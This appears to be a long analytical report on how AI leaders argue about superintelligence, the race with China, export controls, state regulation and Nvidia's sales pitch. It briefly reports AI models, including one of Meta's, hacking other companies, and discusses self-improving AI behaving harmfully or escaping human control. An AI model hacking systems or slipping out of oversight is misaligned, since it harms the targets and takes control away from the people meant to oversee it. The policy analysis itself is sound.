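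Access could also be universal and still very unequal. Zuckerberg promises free versions, but people who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction. A landlord who can afford a thousand times as much computing power as a tenant might have a much better AI lawyer. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, points out that his thought experiments compare one person having superintelligence with everyone having it, but leave out the cases in between.

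Zuckerberg himself identifies a more serious problem, recursive self-improvement. He writes that a self-improving AI might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. A lab with such an AI and 1 per cent of the world's computing power would outmatch everyone else combined, by 100 to 99. He proposes that labs devote enough computing to self-improvement to stay competitive, while committing the "significant majority" to people's own goals. But if 10 per cent of the computing becomes a hundred times as productive and the other 90 per cent doesn't, the 90 per cent would produce less than a tenth of the total intelligence. His proposal therefore works only if the improvements quickly reach the systems that people direct.

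He also argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will already have solved alignment. Meta's own history is a reason to doubt this, because billions of people use its apps, yet in August 2026 it agreed to settle claims by US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports a resulting charge of $9.89 billion. A settlement doesn't prove the claims, but it shows that a product can have billions of users while people still dispute whether it serves them.

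### Slower development and public control

The essay discusses slowing down only in forms that are easy to reject. One is to wait until researchers have perfected a single benevolent superintelligence, which Zuckerberg thinks is impossible. Another is to delay American models alone, and he says even a month's delay could threaten American leadership. He concedes once that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking more time "may lead to safer solutions".

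Zuckerberg doesn't consider a simultaneous slowdown by all the leading developers, which would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. He refused to join the one that his rivals endorsed that September. Yet he assumes in the essay that such cooperation is possible, writing that if a self-improving AI shows any sign of harmful behaviour, the labs "should coordinate and adjust". Labs that could do this in an emergency could presumably make some of the arrangements beforehand.

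The public has a small part in his plan. Governments would receive partly trained models so that they could fix weaknesses in critical systems before release. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release met them. Outsiders can check whether Meta keeps this commitment, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports Meta's concern that his share of the votes "could drop to approximately 53 percent or lower" if he had to sell stock to pay a proposed tax, though 53 percent would still be a majority.

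Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* remarks on "how little room Meta's AI populism leaves for the actual voting public". It reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and plans to spend $65 million in 2026.

Zuckerberg could answer that public control also concentrates power. This is a good objection to a government monopoly, but it is weak against public rules. Billions of people take medicines that regulators had to approve first. A legislature could likewise let everyone use advanced AI while deciding which systems are safe enough to release, or whether developers should build some at all.

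Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* replies that "access is not power," because an agent supplied by a large platform is not under its user's control. Meta's open models partly answer this objection, since people can run and modify them themselves, and Meta can't take back downloaded copies. On the day of the essay, it announced an open model called Muse Glimmer that runs on a personal computer. But a model that small is unlikely to match those run in the largest data centres, so its owner would still depend on a big company for anything close to superintelligence.

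### What a word count can show

PPC Land also counted the words in the 6,542-word essay and found "will" 95 times, "should" 30 times, "would" 22 times and "must" 11 times. The essay contains neither "Facebook" nor "Instagram", and no form of the word "advertising". Its only direct question is whether superintelligence will be centralised or "a tool that empowers everyone".

The missing words are the most useful finding, and anyone can confirm their absence with a search. They show that Zuckerberg described his plans for AI without naming the business that pays for them, but not why he left it out. He may have wanted to hide the connection or thought it irrelevant to an essay about philosophy.

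The count of "will" shows that the essay is far more about the future than about duties, but it is a poor measure of certainty because it includes predictions, promises and conditionals alike. "Everyone will have incredible tools for creation" is a prediction. Zuckerberg's statement that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon" is a promise. He also uses "will" in conditional statements about what happens if other labs lead.

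The 2025 letter uses "will" 15 times in about 600 words, or once every 41 words, compared with once every 69 words in the essay. By that measure Zuckerberg was more certain in 2025, which is odd because he then described superintelligence as only "in sight". One of the 15 is a noun, in a phrase about Meta's "capability and will to deliver new technology". Counting "will" also can't detect the clearest sign that he treats superintelligence as settled, which is a question he doesn't ask.

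### What Meta spends and what it sells

The only sum of money in the essay is a $50,000 bonus for teachers in the Louisiana parish where Meta is building a data centre. Meta has far more at stake. Meta (2026) reported capital spending of $31.08 billion for the second quarter and expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion over the full year. Advertising brought in $59.36 billion of its $60.80 billion in revenue that quarter, or nearly 98 per cent. Capital spending used all but $784 million of the cash from its operations.

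Meta's advertising revenue and capital spending both then grew. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, Meta took in $63.06 billion from advertising and spent $34.91 billion on capital projects, and its free cash flow fell to minus $2.12 billion. It raised the lower end of its full-year capital spending forecast to $135 billion. Its capital spending over the first nine months of the year came to about $86 billion, nearly half its advertising revenue for the period.

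Investors are more likely to accept this spending if they think superintelligence is coming and Meta will help to supply it. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that investors still want to know how the spending will produce returns. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that the company had reached "major milestones" towards personal superintelligence for everyone and that "our investments are paying off".

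In the essay, Zuckerberg also calls for policies that would help Meta, including faster construction of data centres and power plants and fewer restrictions on training data. He defends distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Platformer columnist Casey Newton writes that the proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests", and that distillation would let Meta draw on the work of the leading labs. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of those labs.

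The spending is weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's beliefs than its size suggests. Meta would have to be very confident of getting superintelligence to borrow and build on this scale for that purpose alone, but it already uses AI to choose and place advertisements. PPC Land reports that Meta's automated advertising tools reached an annual revenue rate of more than $75 billion in the second quarter. Much of the new computing could therefore earn money even if superintelligence came decades late.

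### The metaverse

Zuckerberg has bet heavily on a prediction before. In October 2021, he renamed his company after the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets and other devices. In his founder's letter that month, he presented the metaverse as the successor to the mobile internet and said he hoped it would reach a billion people within a decade.

He has until 2031, but in October Meta said it would shift some investment to AI from Reality Labs, its division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, according to Gerut. The division lost $4.62 billion on revenue of $431 million in the second quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg told analysts that he expected the division's results to improve and that it was "trending towards profitability".

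AI already has the users that the metaverse lacked. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and Meta says that 10 million people in the United States and Canada use Muse, its own AI. Advertisers are also paying for what AI does now. Dismissing Zuckerberg's view of AI because he was wrong about virtual worlds would mean ignoring this evidence.

Zuckerberg's record on the metaverse is more relevant to what people will want from AI than to whether anyone will build superintelligence. The metaverse could succeed only if many people chose to spend time in it, whereas a single lab could build superintelligence whether or not the public wanted it. But personal superintelligence, as Zuckerberg describes it, also needs mass adoption, because billions of people would have to trust an agent with their health, money and relationships. In the 2025 letter he also predicted that devices such as smart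 glasses "will become our primary computing devices", and Reality Labs is still losing money trying to make that happen.

### Agreement on arrival, disagreement on effects

Zuckerberg is as critical of other AI leaders as he is of people who want to stop AI. He says it makes no sense to him that people who expect AI to destroy most jobs and leave humanity largely irrelevant would "rush to build that future". In 2025 he had already distanced himself from people in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". VentureBeat interpreted this as criticism of OpenAI, but noted that Altman had also promised everyone a personal team of AI experts.

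Zuckerberg expects more jobs in the long run if superintelligence mainly helps people invent things. Leaders who all expect superintelligence soon still disagree about whether most people will have work. Even if its arrival were certain, that would not settle which of them is right or which policies to adopt.

By the replacement argument, a developer can fear mass unemployment and still build AI. Zuckerberg doesn't mention this obvious answer to his rebuke, though he reasons similarly when he says that any lab that won't let its AI work on improving itself "will inherently fall behind". The argument is also an objection to his own plan. Futurism replied to the 2025 letter that powerful people would use superintelligence to automate other people's jobs, and that if Meta didn't allow this, "your competitors will". It quoted Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who said Zuckerberg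 was wrong to think it matters whether Meta directs superintelligence towards mass automation.

Zuckerberg argues that the alternatives are worse. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the other risks people discuss. He told the Wall Street Journal that the benefits of distributing AI widely outweigh the risks "by quite a margin", according to Quartz (2026).

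*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He cited recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked what made Meta think that "they — or anyone" could control something far more capable. He wants governments to arrange a pause and steer development towards AI tools that people can control.

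Zuckerberg is right that a monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous, and Aguirre's objection is consistent with that. Balancing power between people works only if each person's AI does what its owner wants. If developers can't yet ensure that, giving everyone a copy spreads the problem, and the copies may all share the same fault. Some Meta staff seem to want more time. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop a framework for slowing development, and Platformer reports that they included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

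## The race with China as an argument in AI lobbying

When Zuckerberg warned that a month's delay could threaten American leadership, he was repeating an argument that nearly every large AI company has made in Washington. It usually has four steps:

1. China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting economic and military power.
3. Rules that slow American companies don't slow Chinese ones.
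4. Such rules therefore prevent nothing and hand China the lead.

The argument about a race with China is the replacement argument applied to countries instead of companies. Its supporters treat advanced AI as inevitable but an American victory as uncertain. Google wrote in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of the global competition. Legislators who accept both points will think they can't prevent advanced AI but could easily lose the race to another country.

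The four steps don't specify what the United States should do to stay ahead, so each company can add its own answer.

### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic replied in March, and all four cited foreign competition.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He cited R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He used this to support OpenAI's request that the government protect AI training as fair use, a doctrine under which American courts allow some copying without permission. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American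 companies lost fair use.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest America would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for data. More than 400 Hollywood stars told the administration that AI companies could negotiate licences, as other industries do. Lehane gave no estimate of how much licensing would slow OpenAI. Fees alone would probably not slow it much, since it already planned to spend far more on chips. He would have a stronger case about material from millions of websites, because their owners are too numerous to negotiate with.

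Lehane also counted American state laws among China's advantages, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He proposed exempting companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on the security of frontier models. But the difficulty of obeying many different state laws is a reason for a single national law, which could be as strict as any of them, rather than for a voluntary national system.

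Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, and wanted to keep its access to copyrighted data. It even applied the argument to patents, asking the government to preserve a procedure for challenging wrongly granted patents, partly because foreign owners could use them to block American AI. This may well be good policy, but an argument that applies even to patent procedure could support almost any policy that saves an American company time or money.

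Meta opposed export controls on models that anyone can download. In its submission, which Platformer quotes, it called such models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It also wanted the president to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for these policies before DeepSeek became well known, so DeepSeek wasn't the original reason for them. Platformer also noted that researchers had used Meta's open Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

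Anthropic (2025) told the White House that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." Anthropic was one of the companies building it, though the sentence reads like a fact about the world. On the next page it wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It asked for federal testing of powerful models for national security risks, and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It warned that without enough energy, American developers might have to move operations abroad, which is partly a prediction about its own decisions.

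Anthropic also wanted AI systems to assist federal employees wherever they process text, images, audio or video, which would create a very large market for its products. It also recommended export restrictions on certain model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so this restriction would mostly affect competitors that publish weights, such as Meta.

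According to GZERO Media (2025), Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group called OpenAI's references to Chinese models a "competitive play", because cheap open models threatened OpenAI's business. One could say the same of the other three companies, since each one's plan for beating China would also help it against American rivals or protect it from costs.

### The Senate hearing of May 2025

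On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee with Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. According to the official record of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race". He then presented a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". As evidence he cited the internet, which Congress had regulated lightly in the 1990s, and an American economy that had grown 50 per cent larger than Europe's. This comparison may be a reason for light regulation, but it has little to do with China, whose government controls far more of its economy than any European government does.

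The witnesses wanted "minimal regulation and maximum government support", according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). Two years earlier, Altman had asked Congress for a new federal agency to license and audit powerful models, Fortune (2025) reported. Now he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. He still favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

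Altman could reasonably have changed his mind, because DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models. But China was already a competitor in 2023, when he thought licensing was compatible with American leadership. The politics had also changed, since the new administration was hostile to AI rules. By September 2026 his view had changed again, and he supported a deliberate slowing even though Chinese competition continued.

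Other witnesses were less opposed to common standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST, its standards agency, to work on AI standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

AI companies also disagree about what winning means. Smith, whose company Microsoft sells software and cloud services in much of the world, told the senators that the most important factor was "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". In OpenAI's March submission, Lehane likewise wanted America to be "winning diffusion". Anthropic puts more weight on who has the most capable models. A country could win by only one of these measures, and a policy that helps with one can hurt with the other.

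### Selling chips to China or withholding them

The companies disagree most clearly about export controls on chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, argues that America keeps its lead by selling to China. William Dally, its chief scientist, told senators in 2023 that they had to balance security against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. On this view, Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips stay dependent on American hardware and software, while a ban gives the Chinese chip maker Huawei a protected market.

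Su made a similar argument at the Senate hearing, saying that other technologies would take over if American companies couldn't sell theirs abroad. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports, improve infrastructure to beat China* describes an industry that seized on fear of DeepSeek and Huawei to lobby for looser export rules.

Anthropic used the race with China to argue for tighter export controls on chips. In its March submission, it asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced the year before for sale to China. Anthropic wrote that the H20 is worse than Nvidia's better-known H100 for the first stage of training but excels at generating text. That matters because recent models improve partly by producing many attempted answers and learning from the ones that succeed. To make smuggling harder, Anthropic also asked for a lower limit on orders that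 don't require a licence. Buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without one.

Both sides could be right about the effects they describe. Suppose a ban halves China's supply of computing power for the next five years but leads Huawei to match Nvidia in year six instead of year ten. The ban helps the United States if the decisive advances in AI come within five years, but hurts it if they come in year eight. People therefore have better reason to favour controls if they expect superintelligence soon than if they expect a long contest. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 supports its case for controls, and the rapid progress of 2026 strengthens that case.

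In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also criticised treating AI as a tool of trade policy, meant to spread American technology around the world.

The companies' positions largely match what they buy and sell. Nvidia and AMD sell chips and want more customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use enormous numbers of chips and compete with Chinese models, and all three favour keeping the best chips from China. Google, which designs chips but also rents computing power to customers abroad, asked for "balanced" controls and complained that existing rules placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. A company's commercial interest doesn't determine whether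 it is right, and some of the claims are easy to check, such as how well an H20 generates text. The US government has sided with each camp at different times. It restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, relented in July, and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Supporters of the controls also weaken the first step of the race argument. In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg says export controls have slowed foreign labs. Amodei calls them a major contributor to the American lead. If they are right, China may well build advanced AI whatever the United States does, but American policy affects how soon.

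### Inevitability in the hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how witnesses and senators talked about AI in six earlier hearings, which a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach used thematic analysis, sorting passages from 15 hours of recorded testimony by the ideas they expressed. Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies' work on it serves the nation.

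Dally gives the clearest example of the second. He told the third hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because AI algorithms are public and people can send software anywhere "at the press of a button". This supports only weak inevitability. It also leaves out Nvidia's own chips, which governments can control more easily than software because nobody can send a chip that way.

Altman never told the senators outright that AI was inevitable, but Leach finds that assumption in the two options he described: giving people time to get used to the technology, or building "a super powerful AI system in secret" and releasing it all at once. Both options end with the system in use. This is a fair reading, though Altman was explaining why OpenAI releases its models gradually, and he could compare two ways of releasing a system without claiming they were the only options.

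Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said at the second hearing that some experts had called for a pause, but "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that Blumenthal considered a pause unfeasible because he believed in technological inevitability.

Blumenthal may instead have doubted that his colleagues would act. He was talking about competition without rules, which Congress had the power to change. He still pursued regulation, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence. Leach writes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider rules to slow AI or limit the companies' power. That goes too far, because both men supported licensing that year, and a licensing agency can refuse a licence.

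Leach's analysis can't establish that the industry influenced the senators, because it has no record of what they believed before the hearings and no comparison with senators who heard other witnesses. The order of events also sometimes counts against industry influence. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, two hearings before Dally used the same image. Such ideas also came from outside the companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had signed the call for a pause, told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Lobbyists may have persuaded some senators in private, but showing that would take evidence such as meeting records or earlier drafts of bills.

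Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's position, because witnesses called AI inevitable and yet so fragile that regulation could stifle it. The race argument mostly removes this contradiction, since its supporters think AI is inevitable worldwide even though regulation could stifle it in any one country.

### State laws and election money

OpenAI and Google both wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that this would take an act of Congress. In the most direct attempt, Cruz championed a long moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Cruz voted with the majority. The race argument evidently did not outweigh senators' other concerns, including child protection and states' rights. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to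 challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

States meanwhile kept passing laws. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and, in early 2026, Illinois. These are transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Disclosure takes staff time but need not delay a model, so the warning about China is a weak argument against requiring it.

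Companies and investors have taken the dispute into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It supports one national framework instead of separate state laws. Meta plans to spend $65 million in 2026 for a similar purpose. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

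Amodei accepts much of the race argument and thinks it urgent that democracies stay ahead, but he still favours binding rules. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block any release that poses unacceptable risks. Anthropic already spends heavily on testing, so such rules would probably cost it less than they would cost some competitors. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also suggests a regulatory organisation for frontier AI, and would leave less capable systems to existing law.

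### How much the rivalry justifies

The strongest models in late 2026 are American, but the best Chinese ones are only some months behind, even after several years of chip controls. If the United States alone stopped developing AI for two years, China would very probably take the lead. Most people who worry about surveillance or autonomous weapons would care about that, and the race with China is a good argument against a long halt by one country.

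The race argument is much weaker against short delays. Zuckerberg's warning about a one-month delay concerns the release of models, and the effect of such a delay depends on whether developers can keep working in the meantime. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead and the government takes a month to test each finished model. If the lab works on its next model during the test, every release comes a month late and the lead falls to five months and stays there, so China doesn't "race ahead". If the lab had to stop all work during each test, and finished two models a year, it would lose two months a year and its whole lead in three years.

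Delaying a public release also need not delay the government's use of a model. Zuckerberg himself would give officials early versions, and perhaps a period of advantage in using the most advanced systems, so military and intelligence agencies could keep their lead while the public waited. Zuckerberg says that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced models, which gives a company good reason to hurry but does not as clearly give a country one.

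The second step of the argument, that leadership brings lasting power, is hard to reconcile with another of Zuckerberg's observations, that competitors copy innovations within months. An advantage that rivals can copy so quickly doesn't last. It could last if the leading lab's AI began to improve itself much faster than anyone else's, which is the best reason to think a few months might matter. But developers would also be most likely to lose control in that situation, so a few months of testing would be most useful then.

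Distillation also complicates the third step. Zuckerberg says the United States won't be able to lead if it restricts itself in this area. But a lab can only distill a model it has access to, so each time an American company releases a better model, it also gives foreign labs a better one to learn from. To the extent that Chinese labs rely on distillation, slower American progress would slow them too. It wouldn't stop them, because they also do original research and could do more of it.

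The argument also assumes China would never agree to slow down. Chinese leaders have at least said they want to cooperate. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Such statements are easy to make, and neither committed China to inspections or to limits on its own models. They are weak evidence that China would sign a treaty, but it would be just as premature to assume that it wouldn't. Amodei's plan for a slower pace, published in September 2026, also ultimately depends on China.

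Zuckerberg makes the most sweeping version of the claim when he writes that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a larger national security problem than "any specific issue we'll face in its development". That may be true of many issues, such as a leaked model or a wave of fraud, but his essay also discusses the possibility that people lose control of AI, in which case it would hardly matter which country had been ahead.

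## Nvidia and the cloud companies: adoption as a necessity

The companies that sell computing power tell customers that others are adopting AI and that whoever waits will fall behind, much as AI companies warn Congress about China. The sellers' claim is about using AI, whereas Altman's and Musk's claims were mostly about inventing it. Firms that wait could fall behind even if AI never improved again. If superintelligence arrived next year, the sellers' claim could still be false, because some firms might do perfectly well without it.

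Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026, made the claim repeatedly while in charge. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that he resigned after a disclosure about personal behaviour that the board's chairman called inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The board does not intend to reinstate him. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is now also interim chief executive.

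### "Everybody has to build infrastructure"

When Nvidia announced its results on 19 November 2025, Huang said, "AI is going everywhere, doing everything, all at once." On 26 August 2026 he described an obligation instead, telling analysts that "everybody has to build infrastructure", according to the transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). He reasoned that every industry uses computers, and that computers are shifting from retrieving stored files to generating answers, which takes far more computing power.

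These premises are mostly right, and they make it likely that nearly every firm will use some AI. They don't show that every firm has to build its own, since a firm can use AI without building it, just as a bakery uses electricity without owning a power station. Later in the same call, Huang advised companies to rent intelligence "wherever you can" and said he encouraged Nvidia's employees to use cloud services. He thought major companies, start-ups and "surely every country" should also build AI around what only they know. That is sensible for a drug company with decades of unpublished trial data, but many firms have nothing comparable.

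Nvidia calls the data centres that do this work "AI factories" because they take in electricity and produce tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The name suggests an asset that earns money, but these data centres are worth building only if people buy the tokens. Huang told analysts he had "heard the other day" that data centres now earn back their cost in less than a year. Nvidia's own gain is better documented. By Kress's figures, a gigawatt of data centre brought Nvidia about $18 billion in sales with its earlier Hopper chips and brings about $40 billion with the newest, Vera Rubin.

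Huang's best-known version of the claim is about workers. At a conference in May 2025, he said it was "unquestionable" that AI itself would not take people's jobs, but told the audience that "you're going to lose your job to somebody who uses AI" (transcript in Milken Institute, 2025). TechRadar's *You’re not going to lose your job to AI* reports that he said it again after a keynote speech around the time Nvidia reached a value of $5 trillion. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that by April 2026 he was describing that somebody as a coworker. Huang meant this partly as encouragement, and Fortune (2025) reports his view that AI could bring 40 million people back to work.

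The remark is good advice for one worker, but it doesn't describe what happens when everyone follows it. Suppose a firm needs 100 reports a week and employs ten people who write ten each. If one of them learns to write twenty with AI, the firm can dismiss one of the other nine, and that person does lose a job to somebody who uses AI. If all ten learn, five people can write all the reports, and the five who leave also used AI. All ten keep their jobs only if the firm has a use for more reports. Huang also expects Nvidia's 40,000 employees to work alongside 400,000 AI agents, or even 4 million, which makes it harder to say whether a person lost a job to a colleague or to the colleague's software.

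The large cloud companies, which rent out computing power and buy much of it from Nvidia, have an interest in the same message. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in his April 2025 letter to shareholders that companies that don't plan to use AI in what they offer customers "will not be competitive". He expected this to take more than a year or two but less than ten. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, made a similar argument about his own business in July 2024, telling analysts that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting.

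Satya Nadella of Microsoft has put more emphasis on the industry's dependence on its customers. At Davos in January 2026, he warned that AI could turn out to be a bubble if its benefits didn't spread well beyond technology companies.

### How the forecast can fulfil itself

If every firm believes its rivals will buy AI, every firm may buy it to keep up. The seller's forecast that firms will adopt AI would then come true, whether or not the purchases made anyone better off.

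The table below shows invented profits, in millions of dollars a year, for one of two competing firms. The other firm faces the same choices.

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm adopts** | 9 | 7 |
| **Firm waits** | 10 | 4 |

If both firms wait, each earns 10. If only one adopts, it wins customers from its rival, which drops to 4. The system costs slightly more than those customers bring in, so the adopter earns 9. If both adopt, neither wins customers from the other and both pay for the system, so each earns 7.

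Each firm does better by making the same choice as its rival, so its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do. If the rival waits, waiting earns $10 million a year and adopting earns $9 million. If the rival adopts, waiting earns $4 million and adopting earns $7 million. Let p be the probability a firm assigns to its rival adopting. In millions of dollars, adopting then earns an average of 7p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 2p, and waiting earns 4p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 6p. Adopting is the better choice when p exceeds one quarter. If a seller convinces each firm that there is a one-in-three chance of the other buying, both will buy, and each will earn $3 million a year less than if both had waited.

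If a firm that adopts alone earns 12 instead of 9, adopting is better whatever the rival does, since 12 is more than 10 and 7 is more than 4. The seller's forecast no longer matters, because a firm would buy even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't. The firms still end up with 7 each, less than the 10 each would earn if both waited. Adoption by both would leave them better off only if the 7 also rose above 10, for instance because AI cut their costs or brought new customers to the whole industry.

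Lower profits for the two firms may mean lower prices or better service for their customers. So "adopt or fall behind" can be true for each firm even when adoption by all of them hurts the firms as a group and benefits the public.

### Sovereign AI, from a speech to a purchase

Sovereign AI is the idea that each nation needs its own AI computing and models. In February 2024, Huang told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs "to own the production of their own intelligence". A month later, Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation announced it would build a national AI supercomputer, Gefion, with Nvidia. The deal is an example of sovereign AI in practice, but it did not result from the speech, since the talks must have begun earlier.

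The buyer was a new company, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation, owned by the foundation and a state investment fund. The foundation, whose wealth comes from the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, put in about 600 million kroner and the fund about 100 million, roughly $100 million in all. Nvidia supplied 1,528 H100 chips, and the French company Eviden built the machine. Huang helped the Danish king switch it on in October 2024.

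With Gefion, Denmark got a computer that is under its own laws and that no foreign cloud company can switch off. This benefits hospitals and researchers with sensitive data. But when Denmark wants newer chips, it will still depend on Nvidia or another foreign supplier, and probably on American export policy. Gefion is also small. In August 2026, Kress said that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia processors over about two years, roughly 1,300 times as many as Denmark bought. A country with a computer of Gefion's size can do useful science, but it can't train a frontier model that rivals the American ones.

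Above all, a country needs access to good AI on terms it can accept. Owning the hardware is one way to get it, but a government could also sign contracts with several cloud companies or run the open models that Huang says have reached the frontier. Huang's claim is strongest for countries that have reason to fear being cut off, and much weaker for those that mainly want a good chatbot for their civil servants.

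Sovereign AI has become a large business for Nvidia. Kress said it brought in more than $30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, about 14 per cent of the $215.9 billion in total revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported. In May, Nvidia said its AI infrastructure was running in nearly 40 countries, according to Moomoo. In the quarter that ended in July, sovereign revenue more than tripled from a year earlier, though Kress gave no dollar figure.

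Kress told analysts that these sales go "primarily through the regional neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, so much of the money doesn't come directly from governments. She listed examples in Armenia, India, Australia and Malaysia. She said a country can give such a company land and power "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler", meaning one of the largest cloud companies. Sovereign AI therefore gives Nvidia access to sites and electricity that Amazon or Google might not get. Nvidia also sells to those companies, so it gains whether a country chooses them or a regional neocloud.

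In July 2026, Nvidia announced a more ambitious national project with Noetra, which Kress described as Japan's national AI company. The two companies plan to build an AI factory and use it to create open models for robots and AI agents. Kress did not tell analysts the price.

### Sellers that pay for their own sales

Nvidia also helps finance some of its customers. Kress told analysts in August that the frontier labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", so Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them. It had also arranged for six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up schemes meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

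In a hypothetical investment of this kind, Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on Nvidia's chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia therefore gets its $10 billion back, reports about $7.5 billion in gross profit and owns part of the lab, having spent only the cost of making the chips. This is an excellent deal if the lab thrives, but if the lab fails, the shares are worth nothing and Nvidia has in effect given away chips whose sale it has already reported.

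Nvidia has a different arrangement with some neoclouds. Lenders usually want proof that a data centre will have tenants before they finance it, so Nvidia promises to rent part of the capacity itself if nobody else does. With that guarantee, the neocloud can borrow money and buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets "paid twice", as Kress put it, because it receives both the money from the chip sales and a share of the rent above an agreed minimum.

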